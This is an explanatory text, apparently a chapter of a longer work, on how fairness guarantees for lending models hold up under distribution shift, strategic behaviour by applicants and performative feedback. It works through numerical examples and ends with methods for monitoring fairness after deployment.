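The least specific assumption is that the new population isn't very different from the old one. A common measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between two populations' shares of people in any category, however defined. The people a rule approves are one such category, so if a group's distribution moves by at most d, its approval rate also moves by at most d.

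Write a for the approval rates in the tested population and a′ for those in the new one. Then

a′_men − a′_women = (a_men − a_women) + (a′_men − a_men) − (a′_women − a_women)

Each of the last two terms is at most d in size, and they add up when the two rates move in opposite directions, so the approval gap can grow by at most 2d. If the gap was 0.02 and d is 0.05, the new gap is at most 0.12. With 60% of men approved, a gap of 0.02 gives an impact ratio of 0.97, and a gap of 0.12 gives 0.80.

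The bound holds for any rule and any kind of shift, but it is often loose. Between city A and city B, the share of women above the income line fell by 18 points and the share of men didn't change. A lender that allowed for a shift of 0.18 in women's incomes and none in men's would get a bound of 18 points, which is exactly right, but one that allowed for 0.18 in both groups would get 36 points.

Measures that use outcomes can change more. If the joint distribution of features and outcomes shifts by d within a group, the true positive rate can change by as much as d divided by the base rate, which is the share of the group with the positive outcome. With d at 0.05, the change could be about 7 percentage points if the base rate is 70%, and 50 points if it is 10%, as in many medical problems.

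To choose a credible d, a lender could compare cities it already serves, for example by training a program to guess which of two cities an application came from. If half the applications come from each city, the best possible program is right (1 + d)/2 of the time, so if a program is right 60% of the time, d is at least 0.20. This is only a lower limit, because a better program might be right more often. A new city may also differ from the existing ones more than they differ from each other.

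### Tighter bounds for particular shifts

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, argue that a fairness guarantee should come with the amount of shift it can withstand, much as a measurement comes with a margin of error. Their general bound is the largest unfairness that a rule could show in any population where the shift for each group stays within that group's stated limit. This bound holds by definition, but the difficulty is in calculating it, which they do for several combinations of fairness measure and shift.

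For demographic parity under covariate shift, they compare how common each kind of person is in the two populations. Let ω(x) be the share of a group with features x in the new population divided by the share in the old one, and let β be the group's old approval rate. For two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √( β(1 − β) × variance of ω )

The change in a group's approval rate is the covariance between ω and the decision, so its size can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For women in the two cities, ω is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7 above the line and 0.58/0.40 = 1.45 below it, which gives it a variance of 0.135. The decision has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The bound is therefore √(0.24 × 0.135) = 0.18, which equals the actual change, from 0.60 to 0.42. For a given variance of ω, the bound is largest when a rule approves half of a group.

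The bound becomes loose when the populations differ in ways that the rule ignores. Suppose half of the women in city A are under 40, compared with 80% in city B, and age is unrelated to income. The variance rises to 0.54 and the bound to 36 points, although the actual gap is still 18. A lender can avoid this by comparing only the features its rule uses. Chen and colleagues state the result for covariate shift, but approval rates don't depend on outcomes, so the bound holds even if repayment rates also differ.

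For prior shift, they limit how far each group's base rate can move. If the limit for group g is B_g, then for two groups

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g|

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and base rates that can move by up to 0.2, the approval gap can grow by 24 percentage points, but only if one base rate rises and the other falls. If both fell by 0.2, as they might in a recession, the gap wouldn't grow. The formula also shows a conflict between accuracy and stability, because the more sharply a rule separates repayers from non-repayers, the more its approval rates change when base rates change.

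Chen and colleagues tested these bounds on 1.6 million census records from all 50 states between 2014 and 2018. They trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000, tried a range of cutoffs for men and women, and compared the actual changes in fairness with the bounds. A statistical test suggested that features such as race and working hours differed between states much more than the outcome did, so they used the covariate-shift bounds to compare states. The outcome changed more than the features within a state over time, so they used the prior-shift bound for that comparison.

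Between states, the bound for demographic parity was useful only for some cutoffs. A similar bound for equalized odds overestimated the gap, but less so for accurate models. Over time, the bound for demographic parity was too high but of the same order of magnitude as the actual change. The choice of the prior-shift bound is debatable, because if the share of high earners changes while the features hardly do, the cause may be conditional shift. For example, wages may have risen for people in the same jobs.

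*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) concludes that most shifts in practice combine several kinds, as the skin photographs from Colombia did. Chen and colleagues note that one can't simply add their bounds together then without knowing something about the population in between. The total variation bound still applies because it doesn't depend on the kind of shift.

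### Reweighting old records

If a lender knows what kind of shift to expect, it can estimate results in the new population instead of only limiting them. Under covariate shift, it can reweight its old records until they resemble the new applicants. Each woman's record from city A gets the ratio ω as its weight, 0.7 above the line and 1.45 below it. The estimated share of women in city B who would repay is then

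0.60 × 0.7 × 90% + 0.40 × 1.45 × 60% = 73%

Using the same weights, the lender can estimate that its rule approves 52% of the women and 69% of the men in city B who would repay. It would therefore know before lending in city B that equalized odds fails there.

With many features, most combinations are too rare to estimate their weights by counting. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to train a model to estimate the propensity score e(x), the probability that a person with features x comes from the old population rather than the new one. If the two samples are the same size, the weight is (1 − e(x))/e(x). For women above the line, e is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.42), or 0.59, which gives the weight of 0.7 again.

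Reweighting makes estimates less precise when a few old records must represent many new people. If 1% of old applicants are self-employed but 20% of new ones are, each self-employed person's record counts 20 times. An estimate from 10,000 old records is then about as precise as one from 2,150 records of the new population. If the old data contain no self-employed people, reweighting can't correct for their absence. It also can't supply the outcomes of people the lender refused.

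Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay in both places. This assumption fails if something unrecorded differs, such as how often relatives help with payments. A lender that already operates in several cities can check it by reweighting one city's records to predict repayment in another, then comparing the prediction with what happened. If the method fails between these cities, the lender has little reason to trust it in a new one.

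### Recovering base rates and resetting cutoffs

Under prior shift, the lender can work out a group's new base rate from approvals alone. The approval rate depends on the base rate, the TPR and the FPR, and only the base rate has changed. Solving for it gives

b = (approval rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the women in the new city, the estimated base rate is (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.5. With 1,000 female applicants, the margin of error on the approval rate is about 3 percentage points. Dividing by the 0.60 gap between the TPR and FPR raises it to about 5 points for the base rate. If the gap were only 0.1, the margin would be about 31 points. If the TPR and FPR were equal, the approval rate would be the same whatever the share of repayers, so it couldn't be used to estimate that share.

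Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct risk scores and then restore demographic parity. The correction multiplies each woman's odds of repayment by the ratio of the new odds to the old odds for women as a whole. Those odds fell from 7:3 to 1:1, so the factor is 3/7. A woman with a score of 0.90 has odds of 9:1. The correction changes them to 27:7, which gives a score of 0.79.

The lender then sets a separate cutoff for each group so that both have the same approval rate. To approve 62% of women again, it would have to accept women with lower scores than before, even though fewer women would now repay. The law may also forbid separate cutoffs for men and women.

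In a simulation in which two groups' base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, the uncorrected model had an approval gap of 10.6 points. The full method reduced the gap to 2.0 points, but changing the cutoffs alone reduced it to 2.3, so correcting the scores added little to parity. The correction is mainly useful for estimating how many mistakes the new rule will make before outcomes are known. The full method also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and increased the gap in equalized odds from 0.03 to about 0.15. A lender that used it to gain parity would give up equalized odds, the measure that prior shift leaves intact.

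Restoring parity reduced accuracy more when the new base rates were further apart. Asiaee and Aryan resampled the UCI Adult data to create different shifts. With new base rates of 20% and 25%, restoring parity reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. With 15% and 40%, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

A lender with detailed scores can partly check for prior shift before it knows who repaid. Suppose that in the old population, 30% of the women who would repay had middling scores, and so did 30% of the women who would not. Under prior shift, women in the new population are a different mixture of the same two groups, so 30% of them must have middling scores whatever the base rate. If 45% do, something else has changed. If 30% do, that is consistent with prior shift but doesn't prove it.

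### Conditional shift defeats both methods

Reweighting and the base-rate formula for prior shift both miss a change in repayment that doesn't show up in the applications. In the town whose largest employer closed, the incomes on applications stayed the same while repayment above the line fell from 90% to 70%. The incomes didn't change, so reweighting gives every record a weight of 1 and still estimates a base rate of 78%. The formula also gives 78%, because the approval rate hasn't changed, but only 66% of applicants would now repay.

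*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of methods for keeping models fair in new populations, calls conditional shift the hardest of the shifts that involve features and outcomes. Of the 26 methods it lists, 18 address covariate shift, alone or with other shifts. Only three address conditional shift, and all three need data from the new population. The lender in the town would need recent repayment records, or outside evidence such as local unemployment figures, to know that its estimate was wrong.

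### Changes in group sizes

A change in group proportions is easier to handle, because a lender can often observe or predict it. An increase in male applicants doesn't by itself change the gap between men's and women's approval rates, but the gap can change if the mix of some other characteristic changes within both groups.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of young men, 70% of older men, 30% of young women and 90% of older women. If half of the men and half of the women are young, it approves 60% of each group. If 80% of each group are young, it approves 54% of men and 42% of women, an impact ratio of 0.78. The gap changes linearly with the share of young people, so a lender that expects this share to stay between 40% and 60% has to check only the two ends. The gap is 4 points in women's favour at 40% and 4 points in men's favour at 60%, so it is at most 4 points anywhere in the range.

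*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of training algorithms designed to guarantee with high confidence that a fairness measure will still hold after this kind of change. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, an attempt by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues to reproduce the work, summarises the original claim as a guarantee without any loss in performance, given enough training data. Collecting enough data can be a serious burden. The lender in the example would have to estimate four approval rates instead of two, and would need up to about 1,500 people in each subgroup to know each rate to within 2.5 points with 95% confidence.

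The overall approval rate stays the same for every mix of two groups only if both groups have the same approval rate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* therefore treats demographic parity as a form of stability, and describes how to train models whose overall rate stays close to a chosen target across a range of mixes.

The method trains 30 models, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and looks for a blend of them that stays near the target. With high probability, the result satisfies

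|overall rate − target| ≤ E × (1 + |π − average π| / s)

for every mix in the range at once. Here π is one group's share of the population, s is the standard deviation of the mixes used in training, and E combines the tolerance that the developer chose with sampling error.

The bound widens as the mix of applicants moves away from the average training mix. Suppose E is 0.02 and the training mixes are spread evenly between 10% and 90% women. The overall approval rate must be within 2 percentage points of the target when half of applicants are women, but only within 5.5 points when 90% are. Ordinary fairness corrections limit the gap between groups but not the distance from a target, so a corrected model can still approve far more or fewer people than the lender planned.

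On UCI Adult, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors under a strict limit on demographic parity, but for equality of opportunity all the methods were within half a percentage point of each other. In the test that moved models from California to 11 other states, its rate of positive predictions stayed closest to the target in every state. The rate still varied with the states' racial mix because people of the same race also differ between states. The theory doesn't predict this variation for a perfectly stable model. It assumes that people in the same group are alike in both populations, and a user has to judge whether that holds. Applications can show how many women apply, but not whether the women in a new city resemble those in the old one in other respects.

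### Training against many reweightings

Another approach is to choose a large set of possible populations and train a model to be fair in all of them. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) use the COMPAS data to show why this is needed. A standard fairness method produced a model with an approval gap of at most 0.02, but when they reweighted the records, the gap rose to at least 0.2. The distribution of each single feature hardly changed, so comparing the features one at a time would have revealed almost nothing.

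The training method works like a game between two players. One proposes a model, and the other looks for the weights on the training records that make it appear most unfair. The first then adjusts the model to do better against those weights. After many rounds, the final rule picks at random among the models from the different rounds.

The test let each record's weight vary by a limited percentage and kept the size of each group fixed. On most of the four data sets, the model's gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds grew more slowly than those of existing fair models. The tradeoff was a drop in accuracy of up to 5–10% on the original test data.

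Demographic parity guarantees are hard to extend without some loss. Suppose the weights on people can vary by 20%. Giving more weight to approved people and less to refused ones raises a group's approval rate, and doing the reverse lowers it. If a rule approves 60% of a group, this can move the rate by 8 points either way, whichever features the rule uses, so the gap between two such groups can grow by 16 points. A lender can reduce this effect only by approving almost everyone or almost no one, or by deciding partly by lottery. Equalized odds can avoid this loss, because a perfectly accurate rule approves all repayers and no one else under any weights.

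The paper's theorem covers a much larger set, in which the weights can take any values. Putting all the weight on one approved man and one refused woman would then produce a gap of 100 points, so only a rule that treats nearly everyone alike could pass. The theorem also requires a number of training rounds that grows with the size of the data set, while the experiments used 5 or 10 per run of the fair-training step. The experimental results are therefore encouraging evidence about moderate reweightings, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

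A user has to decide whether the set of weights is large enough to include the new population. Weights apply to whole records, including outcomes, so the set covers some conditional shifts. But weights that vary by 20% can lower a repayment rate of 90% only to about 86%, so the set doesn't include the town, where the rate fell to 70%. Reweighting also can't add a kind of applicant who is missing from the old data.

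### One predictor for many populations

Reweighting requires a new propensity model for each city. Kim and colleagues show how to train a single predictor that gives estimates comparable to those from reweighting in many populations. The lender runs it on every applicant in a new city and averages the predictions. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if, for every new population, its error is at most slightly larger than that of reweighting with the best propensity model of a chosen type.

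A predictor that is right on average for women in city A may be wrong on average for women in city B. If it gives every woman a score of 0.78, it matches the average repayment rate in city A but overestimates repayment in city B, where only 73% of women would repay. A predictor that is right separately for women above the line (0.90) and below it (0.60) gives the correct average of 0.73 in city B without further training.

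Kim and colleagues extend this idea to a large collection C of groups and weightings. Let p(x) be the prediction and Y the outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. They require that for every function c in C,

| average of c(x) × (Y − p(x)) | ≤ α

where the average is over the old population and α is small. This is a form of multicalibration, which researchers first proposed as a fairness requirement, to stop predictors from being systematically wrong about minority groups. The training algorithm searches for a function c on which the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds none.

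Under covariate shift, an average over the new population equals an average over the old one with each person weighted by ω(x), the ratio used earlier. The predictor's error in the new population is therefore the average of ω(x) × (Y − p(x)) over the old one. If ω is in C, that error is at most α. A developer who protects many groups from biased predictions therefore also prepares for every new population whose ω is in C.

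The predictor estimates average outcomes, and doesn't make the lender's decisions fair. To estimate how many repayers the rule approves in a new city, the lender would also need C to include ω(x) multiplied by the decision f(x), since the predictions must then be right on average among approved people. Kim and colleagues point out that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because perfect predictions satisfy it. However, a larger collection takes more records to check, and a smaller one may leave out the shift that actually occurs, which makes the guarantee looser.

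A lender could judge whether C is rich enough by training on some of its existing cities and testing the predictor on the others. Even a very rich collection works only if people with the same features have the same chance of repaying in every city. In the town whose employer closed, the average prediction would still be 78%, twelve points too high.

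## When the decisions change the population

A lender's decisions can change the people it will judge next. Some applicants change their features to pass, and others stop applying because they expect a refusal. The loans also change borrowers' finances, for better or worse. Because the lender's rule causes these shifts, the lender can't avoid them by staying in the city where it tested the rule.

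### Applicants who change their features

Suppose that in city A, 10% of both men and women have incomes just below the line, and 60% of them would repay. All of these men, but only half of these women, can find a few weeks of extra work before they apply, which lifts their incomes above the line. Approval rates rise from 60% to 70% for men and 65% for women, so the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.93. The share of approved people who repay falls from 90% to 86% for men and 88% for women, which is a conditional shift.

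The change can also help the lender. An applicant who pays off old debts to qualify for a loan may become more likely to repay it, just as an exam can lead students to learn the subject.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that tested how 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya respond to a rule. Lenders there score applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid people for changing their behaviour. Each extra cent offered per text message led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only about 0.5.

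The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that a participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. When participants could see the details of the rule, the predictions of standard models became 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% for models designed to withstand manipulation.

In these models, each unit of a behaviour adds β to a person's score, and changing the behaviour by z units costs the person cz²/2, measured in the same units as the score. The best change for the person is z = β/c. If c is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally and the lender can raise its cutoff to compensate. Differences in c cause the harm, because the score then partly measures how easily a person can manipulate it. Björkegren and colleagues estimated these costs from the payments and chose the weights that would predict best after people had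 responded.

The experiment shows that disclosing a rule has a drawback and that careful design can reduce it, but the percentages may not apply to real lending. Even before anyone tried to manipulate it, the simple rule for income explained less than 2% of the differences between people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) is a revised version of the study.

People also respond less predictably than the calculation assumes. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), the Kenyan participants who saw the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that people misjudge how much each feature counts, which can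 lead them to put too much effort into some features and too little into others. These mistakes can help or harm the firm. A lender that assumes perfectly rational applicants could therefore be wrong about how its rule will change the population.

### Applicants who stop applying

Chen and colleagues mention that people may also respond to a lending rule by not applying again. Their absence can make a fairness measure look better or worse even if the rule doesn't change.

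In city B, the lender approves 300 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. Suppose that next year the same kinds of people apply, except that half of the women below the income line don't apply. The lender now approves 210 of 355 women, or 59%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.99, although no additional women receive loans. If instead half of the women above the line don't apply because of the lender's reputation, it approves 105 of 395 women, and the ratio falls to 0.44.

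Departures can also lead to more departures. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) models groups whose share of the population changes with how well the system predicts for them. If members of a group leave because the predictions are poor, the group supplies less of the data for the next model, which may then fit it even worse. The system can settle with one group much smaller and less well served than the other. The paper also finds that common fairness corrections may fail in this situation or prevent the system from settling at all.

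### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study the effect of the loans themselves. In their simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the average change is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises the borrower's score on average only if p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. The average change is about +53 points when p is 0.9 and −15 when p is 0.6. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying will therefore probably repay, but the loan still lowers their score on average.

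A bank usually needs a higher chance of repayment than this to make a profit. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the chance must be above 0.8. A bank that follows its own interest then lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. Borrowers lose this protection if a default costs the bank less than twice what a repaid loan earns, as it might at very high interest rates.

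Requiring equal approval rates, known as demographic parity, can push lending past the point where it helps. Suppose men are four-fifths of applicants, and 60% of them are above the income line. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and 90% of people above the line repay. Without the requirement, the lender approves only people above the line. With it, the most profitable choice is to keep approving 60% of men and also approve 60% of women, including some below the line. The table gives the average change in score over all women who apply, assuming that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged.

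| Women above the line | Repayment below the line | Change if the lender is left alone | Change under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 75% | +22 | +25 |
| 42% | 60% | +22 | +19 |
| 10% | 60% | +5 | −2 |

In the top row, the lender had been refusing women with a 75% chance of repaying because they fell below its 0.8 cutoff. A loan would help these women, since their chance of repaying is above two thirds, so parity raises women's scores further. In the middle row, the additional loans do more harm than good, though women still gain overall. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. In the bottom row, the lender has to approve so many women below the line that women's average score falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

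The effect of parity also depends on group sizes. With equal numbers of men and women in the middle row, the lender would lose less money by refusing more men until both approval rates were 42%. Women would gain the same 22 points as without the requirement, but men's average gain would drop from 32 points to 22. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can cause harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

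They also applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity did not lower it, because the bank approved fewer people in both groups. Neither profit maximisation nor equality of opportunity lowered the average in either case.

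However, Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity can also cause active harm, and that it sometimes leads a bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without this requirement. Errors in the scores change the comparison too. If the bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, it lends that group too little, so a requirement to lend more is more likely to help.

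The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points and followed only one round of lending. The model also leaves out any harm from a refusal, such as a missed chance to start a business. If a refusal lowered people's scores by 20 points on average, a loan that lowered the borrower's score by 15 would be better for the borrower than a refusal.

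Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could choose the approval rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score within a set limit on lost profit. In the middle row of the table, the bank would approve only the women above the line, and in the top row it would approve as many women below the line as the limit allowed. The bank would need to predict the effect of its loans fairly accurately.

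### Retraining until the population settles

A lender can respond to all of these changes by retraining its model on recent data, but the new model then changes the population again. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this cycle in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true.

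The modern theory writes D(f) for the population that results from using the rule f. A rule is stable if no other rule would make smaller errors on the population it produces:

error of f on D(f) ≤ error of g on D(f), for every rule g

Suppose a lender predicts a single repayment rate for a group and charges more interest when the prediction is low. Higher interest causes more defaults, and the actual repayment rate is 0.4 + 0.5 × the prediction. If the lender predicts 60%, then 70% repay. If it retrains and predicts 70%, then 75% repay. Each retraining moves the prediction half the remaining distance to 80%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

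Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable rule whenever

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the population moves when the model's settings change by one unit, and γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the example. If repayment moved by 1.2 points for each point of prediction, every round would take the lender further from the stable rule.

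The theorem requires an error function with a suitable bowl shape. Large neural networks generally lack one, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that later work extended the result to some of them. Convergence also takes time, during which a suboptimal model stays in use (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

### A stable rule can be bad or unfair

A stable rule is the best one for its own population, but a different rule might produce a better population. In the interest example, if the lender predicted that everyone would repay and charged the lowest rate, 90% would repay, compared with 80% under the stable rule. The average squared error would also be lower, at 0.10 instead of 0.16. Retraining would undo these gains, because the first round would lower the prediction to 90% and later rounds would bring it back to 80%.

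Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. An auditor can test for stability by training a new model on current data and checking whether it outperforms the existing rule on those data. But current data generally can't be used to tell how another rule would perform once people responded to it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible rule.

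Stability can also preserve a difference between groups that the lender created. Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women repay at low interest, but only 60% of either group repay at high interest. The lender offers low interest to any group it expects to repay at least 80% of the time. If it starts by predicting 90% for men and 60% for women, it charges women more, and both predictions come true. They are perfectly calibrated within each group, and retraining won't change them. Yet men and women would behave identically on the same terms. (The theorem doesn't apply here because the interest rate jumps at 80%, so several stable rules are possible.)

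A good prediction record is weak evidence that a system is good for people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose using a decision system's influence over the population to reduce inequalities over time. In the earlier example, equalized odds and predictive parity conflicted when 70% of men but only 50% of women would repay. If better loan terms raised the women's rate to 70%, the same rule could satisfy both.

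*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers a different mechanism, which uses incentives to give groups the same error rates even if responding is initially harder for some groups than for others. The mechanism requires treating the groups differently, and the paper acknowledges that this involves a moral trade-off. Both results are theoretical, and a lender that used them would need to know how people respond.

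### Which population the guarantee describes

When a decision rule changes the population it serves, anyone stating a guarantee has to specify which version of the population it covers. The proofs and samples described earlier usually concern people who have not yet responded to the rule. A lender can obtain such a guarantee before making any loans, but the guarantee may fail as soon as applicants learn what the rule rewards and change their behavior.

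A guarantee about the population after deployment is more useful, but it needs evidence about how people respond. If the lender can limit the size of the response, it can use the bounds on distribution shift from the previous section. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) takes a statistical approach. Its algorithm, ELF, lets the user limit the probability of returning a model whose long-term effects are unfair. Methods of this kind estimate delayed effects by reweighting records of what happened to people after earlier decisions (*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, 2024), but a new lender has no such records.

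A guarantee about the final population can hold even when people are harmed along the way. In city B, the impact ratio reached 0.99 because women who expected a refusal stopped applying. A lender that had promised only a ratio above 0.8 next year would have kept its promise. It could instead promise that the ratio will stay above 0.8 every year, or that no group's average credit score will fall in any year. Checking the ratio every year would reveal the initial value of 0.70, but not that women had stopped applying. To detect that, the lender would also have to count loans per resident.

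### Evidence from real systems

There is good evidence that people respond to the rules used to make decisions about them, though much of it comes from welfare programmes rather than lending. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned how a formula decided who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Borrowers respond too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts.

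These findings show that people change their behaviour or their answers, but they don't show how those changes affect the gap between groups. The evidence on delayed effects is weaker still, because Liu and colleagues simulated the changes in credit scores instead of following borrowers.

Recent work has added more theory than field evidence. For example, *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses real data from Germany's public employment service to illustrate mathematical bounds on how well predictions carry over to a population they have changed. Such effects are hard to measure, as its example shows. If a model predicts that someone will be unemployed for a long time, the service is more likely to offer that person training, which may help them find work sooner. Suppose 60 of 100 people would have stayed unemployed without help, and training finds jobs for 30 of them. The records then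 show 30 long-term unemployed where the model predicted 60, so the model appears to have been wrong about 30 people, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened without training.

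## Checking the guarantee after deployment

A lender can't assume that a fairness guarantee from last year still holds. Its applicants may have changed, as the patients did in the veterans' surgery study, and the lender may have replaced its model. It therefore needs a plan, written before launch, covering what to record, how often to test, what result will trigger a new audit, and what to do until that audit is done. New York's Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year, so a problem could last for months before anyone measured it.

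### What a lender can see early

For each application, the lender should record the date, the features, the applicant's group (where the law lets it ask), the score, the decision and the model version. When a loan falls due, it should also record whether the borrower repaid. Without the model version, the lender couldn't tell whether a change in approval rates came from new applicants or from a new rule. It should keep the records of refused applicants too.

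| Information | When the lender has it | What the lender can check |
|---|---|---|
| Features and group | On application | Covariate shift, group sizes |
| Decision | Within days | Demographic parity |
| Repayment by approved borrowers | Months or years later | Predictive parity, calibration |
| Repayment by people it would normally refuse | Only if it lends to some of them | Equalized odds |

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. During it, financial firms commonly monitor the mix of applicants with the population stability index:

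index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Practitioners usually treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate, and the loan example shows how it can fail. Between city A and city B, the share of women above the income line falls from 60% to 42%, which gives an index of 0.13 for women. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the lender calculates one index for everybody, the result is 0.03. Both figures are below the threshold, although the impact ratio has fallen from 1.0 to 0.70. The lender should therefore track approval rates by group as well as features.

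Solozobov also tested early-warning signals on about 590,000 card and online transactions from a fraud data set, after introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the mix of features. They missed the change that made transactions with the same features more or less likely to be fraudulent, which no method can detect from features alone. The lender in the town whose largest employer closed would have the same problem.

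Some monitoring software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own scores. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a score of 0.90, the software predicts that 900 will repay. In the town, it would still predict 900 when only 700 would repay, so the estimate would be wrong just when the lender needs it. Missed first payments would be a better early sign because they reflect borrowers' actual behaviour and appear within weeks, but their relationship to eventual default can also change.

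### How many applicants a check needs

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for men and 55% for women. The lender wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the rates are equal (the 5% level) and detects this gap 80% of the time (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / gap²

where p is the average of the two rates, here 0.575. The answer is about 1,530 men and 1,530 women. The 770 per group that are enough to estimate a gap to within five points would detect a real five-point gap only about half the time.

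A lender with 500 male and 500 female applicants a year would need three years of data. After one year, it could detect only gaps of about nine points or more with the same reliability. Large gaps show up much sooner, and about 120 people per group would be enough to detect the 18-point gap in city B.

A large total sample doesn't help much if one group is small. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore sets a minimum sample size for each group, and points out that manipulation could change the groups' proportions. A test can be useless when a group is very small. If a lender refuses 40% of all applicants, the chance that it would refuse three particular people is 6.4%, so even refusing all three members of a group isn't significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for any group size and refusal rate.

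Detecting gaps in error rates takes still more people, because only those with the relevant outcome count. In simulations from *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, tests with 8,000 patients per group had 73% power to detect a five-point gap. None of the 78 subgroups in the paper's benchmark had that many patients. Half had about 300 or fewer, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. A hospital could learn almost nothing about those 30 patients from an audit that found no significant gap.

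### The cost of checking every week

A lender that tests at the 5% level every week, using only that week's applicants, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93. If it instead retests all applicants to date each week, the chance is about a third, still far above 5%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that an ordinary test is valid for only one look at the data. The lender could divide the 5% among 52 tests, but each test would then need more than twice as many people.

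Sequential tests, like the sampling tool VeriFair, stay valid however often the lender checks the results. One simple sequential test keeps a running score. Suppose the lender pairs each woman who applies with the next man, and ignores pairs who get the same decision. If approval rates are equal, the man and the woman in each remaining pair are equally likely to be the one approved. The score starts at 1, and the lender multiplies it by 1.1 when only the man gets a loan and by 0.9 when only the woman does. When approval rates are equal, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average.

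*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the general method. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that, if nothing is wrong, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The lender can therefore check the score daily for years while keeping the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if approval rates change, as long as they stay equal for men and women.

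In city B, the man is the one approved in 67% of the pairs that count, and the score typically reaches 20 after about 190 pairs. With approval rates of 60% and 55%, it takes about 1,170 pairs. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would cut the 190 pairs to about 115, but with the smaller gap the score would hardly grow. The lender has to choose the multipliers before it sees each result, so it must decide which gaps it most wants to catch quickly.

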